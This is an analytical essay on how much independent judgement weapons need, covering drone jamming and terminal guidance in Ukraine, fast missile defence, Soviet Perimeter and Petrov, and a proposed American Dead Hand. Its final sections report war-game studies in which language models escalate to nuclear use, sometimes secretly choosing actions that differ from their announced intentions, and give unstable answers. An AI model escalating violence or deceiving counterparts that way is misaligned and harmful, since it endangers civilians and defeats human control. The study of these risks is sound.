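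Beskrestnov works for the Ukrainian side and rejects Russian claims that Ukrainian jamming sends the drones into civilian buildings. But if his sequence of events is right, Russia switched the drones over Kyiv from stored coordinates to human pilots, and then back to stored coordinates with a less accurate way of finding them. It never responded to the jamming there by giving the drones judgement.

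The war also provides an example of an enemy exploiting a fixed rule. Some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret told The Kyiv Independent that his unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. Russia could fix this with a better rule, such as one that makes a drone turn back the first time it is jammed and hold its course the next time. People can rewrite such rules quickly. Secret says that when Russian engineers change a drone's programming or hardware, his unit can lose, overnight, the ability to bring it down.

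### Terminal guidance and its hit rates

On the front line, the main answer to jamming is terminal guidance. CSIS describes how it works in VGI-9, a targeting system widely used on small Ukrainian drones. The pilot flies the drone by video. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot locks onto a target, the software flies the drone into it, even if the link is lost. A rival module from The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. One of its algorithms tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline as it moves. Some of Russia's Geran drones can likewise keep following a target the pilot has selected, even after jamming cuts their radio link.

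Terminal guidance works against portable jammers because the drone can lock on to its target before it comes within the jammer's range. CSIS puts the average lock-on range in combat at 1 kilometre for software that recognises targets, and a portable jammer reaches 300 metres. At 20 metres a second, a drone crosses those last 300 metres in 15 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 125 metres. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would miss the vehicle, but one that tracks it should still hit. Terminal guidance also helps when the radio works, because the picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and a vehicle moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

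The most quoted evidence for terminal guidance is a claim that it raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS published those figures in March 2025 and reported that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. It described no trial and gave no count of flights or hits, and its interviewees for the study included makers of guidance systems.

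The 80% figure had been circulating since the previous summer, first as a forecast and only later as a reported result. In July 2024 Makarchuk told Reuters that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, according to Kyiv Post. He thought AI could raise the rate to 80%, GZERO reports. That October, *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets* (2024), from the trade site Defensemirror, reported that the rate had already risen from 50% to 80% and credited a scout drone that identifies targets. The sources therefore disagree about both the starting rate and the cause of the improvement.

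CSIS's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It summarises a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% as a three- to fourfold improvement, but the range is 3.5 to 8 times. Elsewhere it gives highly skilled pilots a success rate of 30–50%, and for them the improvement would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times. The drone will probably reach the tank, but it may miss the weakest point and fail to destroy it. CSIS adds that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine, but this is largely the same claim, since a drone that hits 12% of the time needs about eight attempts on average, and one that hits 75% of the time needs 1.3.

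Terminal guidance very probably raises hit rates, especially for beginners, because it takes over from the pilot in the part of the flight where jamming and slow video do most damage. The exact figures are less certain because they don't come from a test. Breaking Defense (2025) used a three- to fourfold gain in hit rates to estimate what a million such drones could do, at a time when only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance.

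The gain from terminal guidance, however large, is poor evidence for independent judgement, because a person still chooses the target and decides to attack it, and the software only carries out that decision. If terminal guidance works as well as its makers claim, further autonomy can also add less. Where 75% of drones already hit, software that chose its own targets could raise the hit rate by at most 25 percentage points.

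Terminal guidance can't help a drone whose pilot never sees the target. If a jammer reached 5 kilometres instead of 300 metres, the same drone would fly without a link for just over four minutes. By then the vehicle could be anywhere within about 2 kilometres of where the pilot last saw it, an area of nearly 14 square kilometres, and a person or a machine would have to find it again.

### Ways to keep a person in control

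A force can avoid much of this problem by not using radio. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the drone's pictures, which a radio jammer cannot affect. But the spool's weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry or how far it can fly, and the cable can snag or break. Such drones suit a front line where the targets are within reach of the cable, but not attacks on targets hundreds of kilometres away.

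Relays can extend the link instead. A second drone flying higher can pass signals over a hill to one that has dropped behind it, but CSIS warns that relays are not always available or reliable in battle. Better radios also help. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine a drone built to US military requirements from the early 2010s. It therefore used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming easily defeated it. Its successor resists jamming and can navigate without satellites.

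In 2024 another American company, Shield AI, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found an anti-aircraft missile battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. The aircraft's software could work out its position without satellite signals, so it could navigate despite jamming, and people could still choose what to fire at.

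Some pilots have kept control at much greater distances. The Ukrainian Lyutyi drone attacks oil refineries more than 1,250 kilometres away. Its operator receives a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, with a route that avoids Russian air defences, yet CSIS reports that people mostly fly the final approach by hand. Ukrainian officials will not discuss how they maintain the link. If the link failed, the drone would still need terminal guidance, but it would not need to choose a target, because a refinery is a fixed site that can be chosen before launch.

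### Weapons that choose a target

The second premise, that people can't specify the target beforehand, is most plausible for moving targets beyond the reach of a reliable link. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation conducted with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, explains why Russia would want a weapon that searches an area by itself. Without a satellite network like Starlink or a complex chain of relays, long-range weapons can attack only places whose coordinates people already know. A weapon that searches could also attack vehicles and other moving targets. The hardware is no longer an obstacle. In the 1980s, cruise missiles compared pictures of the ground with stored images. A Russian unit for doing this weighs about 20 kilograms, but a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job.

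AIN also argues that large numbers of cheap weapons make up for a 25% error rate. This is true if an error means missing the target, but if it means hitting the wrong thing, 1,000 weapons make 250 wrong strikes, and more weapons would make more wrong strikes. Under the single-strike threshold, C/(1 + C), a 75% chance of being right is enough only if the harm from a wrong strike is less than three times the benefit of a right one. An attacker that cares little about civilians would readily accept that error rate, but one that is held accountable for harming them might not.

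The best-documented case of a weapon choosing a target in this war is from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times based its findings on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area and that its software had then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, according to IBTimes' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Drones recovered in the region carried small Nvidia computers and had no communication antennas. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that the computer was not sold in Russia but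 was available through resale markets.

The missing antennas matter more than the computer, because the computer would be just as useful for terminal guidance. A drone without a radio has no pilot to choose its target or call it off. But the conclusion about the propane tanks is inferred from wreckage and training images, mostly by people on one side of the war.

If it is correct, the drone made a target decision but no mission decision. People chose the area, trained the software to recognise certain objects, and sent the drone there to attack one of them. This is an area search, like the Harpy's, with a neural network in place of a list of radar signals. The drone may have correctly identified a propane tank and still killed a 19-year-old student, because a target description like "propane tank" doesn't cover who is standing beside it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that, with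 all such weapons, the lost link that creates the need for autonomy also removes the person who could stop a mistake.

Ukrainian officials have identified other Russian drones that may choose targets, including the V2U, which uses the same type of computer, and the MS001, which air defences intercepted in the Sumy region. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operator, but terminal guidance alone could make this possible. Kot's *Такого нападу на Україну ще ніколи не було* repeats a claim that a Ukrainian system in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers on its own, but does not identify the weapon, place or date.

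Weapons that choose targets still seem rare. In March 2025 Bondar said that "killer robots" had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Three weeks before the Zaporizhzhia strike, Valle (2026) wrote in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew Ukrainian drones by hand as far as the target, and that full autonomy might be possible but was hardly desirable for military reasons. That judgement may hold for Ukraine's small drones, whose pilots are usually close enough to find a target, but it fits Russia's long-range weapons less well.

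### Under water

Communication underwater is difficult even without jamming, and Defense One lists undersea operations among the reasons governments might want autonomous weapons. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs a typical drone's radio signal within a few centimetres. Very long radio waves can reach a submarine perhaps 20 metres down, but they carry data far too slowly for video. Sound travels well through water, but at about 1,500 metres a second, a question and its answer would take 40 seconds over a distance of 30 kilometres. An enemy with a hydrophone could also hear both.

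A person can stay involved underwater too. Many modern torpedoes trail a wire or fibre back to the submarine that fired them, which lets the crew steer them or change the target. An uncrewed vehicle can come up at set times and raise an aerial, although this risks detection.

Neither is much use for a weapon that has to wait silently for weeks, such as a mine. If a submarine passes, the weapon has to attack or let it go before it could safely contact an operator, so it is hard to avoid letting the weapon choose targets within a set area. This is less dangerous than on land, because there are few civilians under water and little else resembles a submarine. The weapon would still have to tell enemy submarines from friendly or neutral ones, which a force can make easier by keeping its own submarines out of the area.

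### Seconds to decide

Speed can leave people too little time to make a decision even when the link works. A ship's radar can't detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, which is about 28 kilometres away for a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile 5 metres above it. If the crew detects the missile at a rounded distance of 30 kilometres, it arrives in 100 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. At 1,000 metres a second, it arrives in 30 seconds.

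The crew can't use all of that time to decide, because their interceptor has to fly out to meet the attacker. Suppose they want to destroy the attacker at least 5 kilometres away, and their interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second. They might also want a second shot, after taking 3 seconds to see whether the first missed.

| Speed of the attacking missile | Time until impact | Time to decide, with one shot | Time to decide, with two shots |
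|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 100 seconds | 78 seconds | 68 seconds |
| 1,000 metres a second | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 4 seconds |

An Aegis crew that needs just under a minute to work out a shot by hand would have time to fire at the slower missile. Against the faster one, a sailor would have time to approve a shot the computer had prepared, but not if the crew also wanted time for a second shot. The five-second pause that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would leave no time for a second shot, which is a good reason for its exemption for urgent defence. Several missiles at once would leave even less time for each.

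Montgomery argues that American policy-makers insisted on human judgement because of outdated assumptions about how much time people would have. In her fictional attack, the crew has less than five seconds after the alarm. Missiles flying at three times the speed of sound would be only about 5 kilometres away when the alarm sounds, so under the assumptions above even an immediate launch would be too late. Earlier detection would help that ship as much as a faster decision.

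Speed strongly supports the third premise, that inaction does more harm than the expected errors. In the earlier threshold for a strike, C was the harm of hitting the wrong thing. Let S be the additional harm if the weapon holds its fire and the object is hostile. The weapon should fire when the probability that the object is hostile is greater than C/(1 + C + S). A strike drone that lets a truck go loses only an opportunity, so S is close to zero, and if C is 9, the drone should be 90% sure the truck is hostile before it fires. If a ship's safety is at stake and S is 90, the threshold falls to 9%.

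The premise is therefore weak for an attacking drone, unless its attack has to succeed at once, for example to stop an enemy column before it crosses a bridge.

The threshold for a ship is low only in wartime. Montgomery warns that China could mistake an accidental launch in the South China Sea for an attack. If an accidental launch might start a war, C could be 900 instead of 9, and the threshold would rise back to 91%. Fast machines can also react to each other before anyone understands what is happening. In May 2010, automated trading drove the Dow Jones index down nearly 10% in minutes, and Defense One raises the possibility of a similar "flash war" between weapons.

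The need for speed is a reason to let a weapon fire without a person approving each shot, but it is also a reason to use a fixed rule. A computer can check almost instantly whether an object is fast, low and heading for the ship. Working out what the captain would want takes longer and adds little, because the aim of keeping the ship safe doesn't change in the 30 seconds available to respond.

### One operator and many drones

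A shortage of pilots adds to the pressure to move decisions onto the weapon, because if each drone needs its own pilot, a force can't fly more drones at a time than it has pilots. Taking soldiers off the battlefield does not by itself remove this limit. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but CSIS reports that people controlled the machines manually from a distance.

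There is little published evidence on how many drones one person can direct. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that some attacks used about 20 drones, according to West Hawaii Today. Some of the drones flew to the target while the rest distracted or destroyed air defences, and AI helped to spot threats and plan routes under human oversight. The official did not say how many people operated them. GZERO describes software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer that is meant to require people only to approve strikes. As of March 2025, however, CSIS had found only small experiments with swarms, and no system in which drones truly coordinated with each other.

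If each drone flies itself for N seconds and then needs an operator for I seconds, one operator can look after roughly (N + I)/I drones. When drones are flown entirely by hand, N is zero and an operator can handle only one. If each drone flies itself for ten minutes and the operator then needs 30 seconds to find and approve a target, an operator can handle 21. Most of the increase comes from automatic flight, which involves no decision about what to attack.

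This works only if the drones arrive one after another. If 20 reach the target area together, the last has to wait nine and a half minutes for approval. Attackers often want their drones to arrive together, which can overwhelm the defences. They could have more operators ready for those few minutes, or let one operator approve a whole formation of vehicles and let software divide the vehicles among the drones. In that second case, the operator would still have chosen the group, so the weapons would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive.

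A drone that flies to the stored coordinates of a known building needs no operator's attention after launch, so Russia can send hundreds in a night without hundreds of pilots. Numbers alone therefore justify letting drones choose their own targets only when many drones have to attack scattered, moving targets at the same time. A radio specialist with Ukraine's military intelligence told The Kyiv Independent that he worried most about swarms in which each drone finds and strikes a target with no pilot watching.

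### How much autonomy each pressure justifies

The pressures lead to different designs, and several of them leave the target decision with people.

| Pressure | Least autonomy that deals with it | Who makes the target decision |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming close to the target | Terminal guidance | The pilot |
| Jamming over a wide area, target fixed | Stored route and coordinates | People, before launch |
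| Jamming over a wide area, target moving | Fibre or relays within their reach, area search beyond it | The pilot, or the weapon within set limits |
| Long waits under water | Area search | The weapon, within set limits |
| Very fast missiles | A fixed rule for a small area around the ship | The weapon, within set limits |
| More drones than operators | Automatic flight and approval of whole groups | The operator, except against scattered moving targets |

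Pressures that justify letting a weapon make mission decisions, such as whether its attack still makes sense, are much harder to find. None of the weapons documented in Ukraine makes that decision. Jamming gives armed forces little reason to build one that does, because it also cuts the weapon off from news, such as a ceasefire, that many mission decisions depend on.

Judgement would be more useful when the weapon can detect the relevant facts with its own sensors. A drone that has lost its way over Kyiv could recognise that a random strike would achieve nothing and come down in an empty field. But a rule could produce the same result by forbidding an attack whenever the drone's estimate of its position might be wrong by more than, say, 500 metres. If Russia is content to hit the city at random, it has no reason to give the drone such judgement or such a rule.

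The case for letting a weapon make a mission decision is strongest in a long operation out of contact, when conditions change in ways that the weapon can detect but planners could not list in advance. A month-long patrol by an underwater vehicle might be an example. But its commander could make the permission to attack expire every few days unless somebody renewed it at a scheduled contact. This would limit the damage from an outdated order, even when the vehicle could not detect that the order had become wrong. The vehicle's own judgement would then be useful only between contacts, and mainly for deciding to hold fire.

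## Nuclear retaliation: both designs at their extreme

Link loss would matter most in a nuclear war. A first strike might kill the only leaders who can order retaliation, or cut them off from their forces, and the surviving people or machines would have to decide whether to fire. Governments have planned for this since the 1950s, and their plans show how far they trusted each design when a mistake could kill millions of people.

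### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons to launch whenever a legitimate authority orders it, and never to launch otherwise. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. According to War on the Rocks, the certainty of retaliation is supposed to deter an attack, while political control prevents accidents and unauthorised use.

The two demands conflict because a measure that serves one usually harms the other. If a weapon works only with a code that the president holds, a rogue officer can't fire it, but neither can a loyal crew after the president has died. According to *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought leaders had asked American commanders "to do the impossible", since they wanted forces that could attack at any time and under every conceivable circumstance.

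Small failures do far more harm on the "never" side. If 10% of 1,000 weapons fail to launch when ordered, 900 still do. But if each of the 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance each year of launching without an order, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will do so within 50 years.

A state can make retaliation more certain by letting officers decide. President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, without knowing exactly when or how they would use them. This is delegation in the economists' sense. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger stability if they pass the ability to use nuclear weapons to lower-level commanders early in a crisis.

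### Why a fixed response can deter

The other way is to fix the response beforehand. The case for doing so is that a leader who still had a choice might decide not to retaliate, and an enemy who expected that might attack. Once the enemy has attacked, the threat of retaliation has failed, and carrying it out would kill millions more people without saving those already dead. It might also provoke further strikes.

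Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining, argued that people can make a threat more believable by giving up their freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has less reason to hope that it will. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises Schelling as arguing that credibility depends on communicating resolve and constraining one's own future options, as well as on military strength.

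Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, took this idea to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer connected to sensors and to a device that could kill everyone on Earth. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device, and nobody could stop it. Kahn thought the machine would be a frightening and persuasive deterrent, but he opposed building it because people could not control it and a single failure would kill everybody.

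A machine free to reconsider would weaken the threat of retaliation. Suppose engineers gave it the same instruction as the drone on its way to the bridge, to call off the attack if it no longer served its purpose. A nuclear threat is meant to prevent an attack, so once an attack had happened, a machine that reasoned well would see that retaliating no longer served that purpose and would not fire. An enemy who understood this would have less reason to fear it. Engineers could instead tell the machine to retaliate whatever it concluded, but it would then be following a pre-set response.

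Committing to nuclear retaliation in advance is a much better reason for a fixed response than any that applies to ordinary strikes. Commitment is useful only when the enemy knows about it and changes its behaviour as a result, so a commander who sends a drone to destroy a column gains nothing from being unable to call it off.

Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people have less control over it.

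Retaliation can deter without being certain. Suppose an attacker gains *G* from a first strike that goes unanswered and loses *L* from one that meets retaliation. If the probability of retaliation is *r*, the strike's expected value is (1 − *r*)*G* − *rL*, which is negative whenever *r* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is 20 times the gain, a 5% chance of retaliation is enough, so an officer who would probably fire deters almost as well as a machine that certainly would. The exception is an attacker that expects to suffer terribly anyway, for example because it believes the other side is about to strike first. If retaliation would add a loss only twice the gain, its probability has to be above one third.

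### Perimeter

The best-known system for retaliating after a country's leaders are dead is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1984 and put into service in 1985. Much of the public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build it and spoke to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009). That article and ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* together give the following sequence.

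| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Officials switch the system on during a crisis | People |
| Detection | Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion | The machine |
| Contact | If the sensors indicate an attack, the system tries to reach the political and military leaders | The machine |
| Transfer | If it cannot reach them, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker | The machine, by a fixed rule |
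| Launch | The crew can send up command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the missiles | The crew |

On this account, Perimeter's fixed rule determined who could order a launch, but a person still decided whether to launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, describes the system as giving one man in a hidden bunker the authority to retaliate. He would make a mission decision with no superior to consult.

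It is unclear how much of a safeguard he would be. Thompson points out that soldiers learn to follow checklists. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." By the calculation above, his hesitation would have reduced Soviet deterrence only a little, and it might have stopped a launch that nobody should have ordered.

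The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, even though a doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. In *The Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an extract published by The Dish (2009), Thompson explains that Soviet officials were secretive and feared that the Americans might disable it, but also that they built it "to deter themselves". A leader who received an unclear warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the attack was real and killed him. A mostly fixed response could therefore give people more time to use their judgement.

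It is still uncertain how automatic Perimeter is. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the system, also known as Dead Hand, as allowing a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. It lists a false indication of attack by Perimeter as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war with Russia, along with a false alarm from the early-warning system and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia's borders. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter existed, and Russian state media have since suggested that it has been upgraded, including with a connection to early-warning radars. Outsiders cannot check whether these changes altered the crew's role.

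Requiring several conditions should prevent false triggers, but less reliably if one event can satisfy more than one of them. Suppose that during a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely indicating an attack and the links to the leaders have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the links together. If one in ten false indications came from an event like that, the chance of both failures would rise to about 1 in 9,000. These figures are illustrative, but this kind of risk is why the crew matters. Its position would be very difficult, because every condition in the rule would be met even though nobody had attacked.

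### Petrov's report

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning bunker when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He found it strange that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The alarm was false, and was probably caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

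Petrov could not have launched anything himself, so it is too strong to say that he alone prevented a war. But his superiors would have had only minutes to respond. At its peak, the Soviet arsenal had thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

A 50% chance that an attack is real would be far too low to justify launching in most circumstances. At those odds, a launch makes sense only if waiting through a real attack would do more harm than attacking a country that had done nothing. The harm from waiting depends on how many weapons would survive. A country with well-hidden submarines can retaliate later, so it loses little by treating a doubtful warning as false. A country that would lose most of its missiles in their silos is under more pressure to launch. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental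 Launch* (Podvig, 2006) similarly argues that cutting the number of warheads on high alert to about 500 on each side would not reduce the danger of a launch on a false alarm, because it would do little to make Russian forces less vulnerable to a first strike.

Someone who prefers fixed rules could say that engineers can now turn Petrov's reasons into a rule. A system that retaliated only if both satellites and radars detected an attack would have done nothing in 1983. A similar check helped in the United States in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused American warning screens to show incoming Soviet missiles. Officers found that the sensors themselves had detected none.

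But people could write such a rule with confidence only after learning how the satellites had failed. Petrov recognised that the warning made no sense before anyone had explained why. A permanent rule to distrust warnings of small attacks would also be a poor one, because an enemy who knew about it could start by firing five missiles at the command centres.

Petrov's case is good evidence for keeping a person who can doubt the machine, but weaker evidence for giving the machine its own judgement. A capable system might have flagged that five missiles were too few for a real attack. It might also have assigned high confidence to the satellite data for reasons nobody could inspect, a danger that *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out. Petrov's story is also famous because he guessed right, and another officer who thought the odds were even could have dismissed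 a real attack.

### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggest an AI-based system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and direct the forces. They argue that the United States designed its nuclear command system when missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory and left time to react. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI are now shortening that time, they write, and the president may be unable to make a considered decision and send out orders before an attack arrives.

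*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised the plan as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button, but the plan's wording describes something closer to a fixed rule triggered by a machine's assessment. People would choose the responses in advance, and software would determine whether an attack was under way. The false alarms of 1980 and 1983 both began when warning systems wrongly reported an attack.

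Most of the replies were hostile. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American Dead Hand should "remain a dead issue". Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in September 2019 that he strongly supported military AI but would hesitate to use it in nuclear command and control. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, took the opposite approach to the same shortage of time. The United States can respond while an attack is under way, before it loses most of its forces or the president, and he proposed adding the option to respond later, which he thought would make everyone safer.

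Delaying the decision to retaliate seems better than automating it if enough weapons and communications would survive an attack. Leaders would not have to decide so quickly, whereas an automated system would act on whatever the sensors report in the first few minutes. Lowther and McGiffin's strongest case for automation is an attack that leaves the missiles usable but nobody able to order their launch. Even then, a system can pass launch authority to a surviving officer instead of firing, as Perimeter shows.

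### Language models in simulated crises

No government is known to have built a nuclear system that uses independent judgement, but researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. In a key early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model run eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to a nuclear attack. They tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

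All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and none showed a statistically significant reduction in tension over a simulation. In the scenario that began without conflict, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of the actions by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 launched none. The rate was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Companies replaced these models long ago, and Rivera and colleagues presented the study only as a proof of concept.

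Payne tested newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

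At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Deliberate all-out nuclear war was rare, and in the main text Payne attributes the only such choice to Gemini. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because of the accident rule, although Payne writes in some footnotes that it chose to.

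GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is the most worrying result for anyone trying to predict a model's behaviour, because a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline might have judged GPT-5.2 very restrained.

These rates probably overstate what the models would do in a real crisis, because the game rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. In addition, 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

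*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios with different countries and wording, repeated every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

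Part of the difference from Payne's 95% comes from what each study counted. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in nearly half the games. The rest of the difference may come from the game's rewards, the back-and-forth between opponents, or the choice of models.

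The answers in the larger study were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, though only the order of the options changed between runs. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues say this gap may partly reflect real differences in strategy. The study had no human answers for comparison, and a single multiple-choice question leaves out private signals, consultation with allies and requests for more information.

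The language a model reasons in can change its decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the prompt stayed in English, it launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. Five other models usually launched in every language tested. Touchent designed the exercise as a board game in which launching guaranteed victory, so the launch rates are weak evidence about real crises. The effect of language is harder to dismiss, because language has no bearing on the strategic situation.

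Better instructions may help. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's war game. But lowering average escalation would not be enough for nuclear command. Deterrence can work despite some doubt about whether a country would retaliate, but a system that launches in one run out of five fails the "never" requirement.

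### Promises to keep people in control

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that had made some form of this commitment: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which does not officially acknowledge its arsenal, and North Korea.

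North Korea has moved towards a fixed response. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer would carry out the strike. Publicly committing to retaliate makes sense for a small country, which might reasonably fear that an enemy would try to kill its leader first.

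The seven commitments are good evidence that governments do not want a machine to make this decision, but they are weaker as a guarantee that no machine will. The US–China statement is not a treaty and has no inspections, and one country would have difficulty verifying what another's command software does. In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in 2023 to require human oversight of nuclear launches, and a 2026 Senate bill addresses the same subject.

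A promise of "human control" can also cover very different arrangements. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would seem to satisfy it, because an officer makes the final decision. So would giving a president five minutes to approve a strike that software has recommended. Jensen and colleagues warn that language models may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders even if people keep the final choice. A promise that covers only the launch decision would not have prevented the false alarm of 1983, which started in the warning system.

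## The view that autonomy will be pursued regardless

Governments have promised human control only over nuclear weapons. For other weapons, several writers expect autonomy to spread even if most commanders would rather make the decisions themselves. The weak version of this prediction is that machines will take over more of the tasks in an attack, including the choice of target, as they have since the homing torpedo. The strong version is that armed forces will also build weapons that use independent judgement. Only the strong version bears on whether armed forces would choose such weapons over ones that follow pre-set responses.

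### War too fast for people

Adams (2001) argued in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal, that future weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and the battlefield too complex for people to follow. If so, commanders' preferences hardly matter, because an officer who insists on making the decisions will lose to one who lets the weapons make them. Simonetti and Tripodi note that later writers call this kind of fighting "hyperwar" and expect people to make almost none of the decisions in it.

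Adams was right that some weapons leave people only seconds to react. But a large number of targets is a different problem, because a force can divide the work among more people. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of their war with Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. One officer approving 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while fifty officers sharing the work would have 72 minutes. Adding officers doesn't help a ship's crew when a single missile is 30 seconds away, but a pre-set response does.

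Forecasts like Adams's also have a mixed record. Herr (2015) answered in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* that analysts have exaggerated the obsolescence of people in combat before, citing an example from the 1960s. American planners then expected guided missiles to make dogfighting skills unimportant, and the F-4 fighter entered service without a built-in gun. Its missiles often missed over Vietnam. The Navy opened a school to teach dogfighting again, and later F-4s had a gun. The planners were partly right, though, since missiles became the main weapon in air combat a few decades later.

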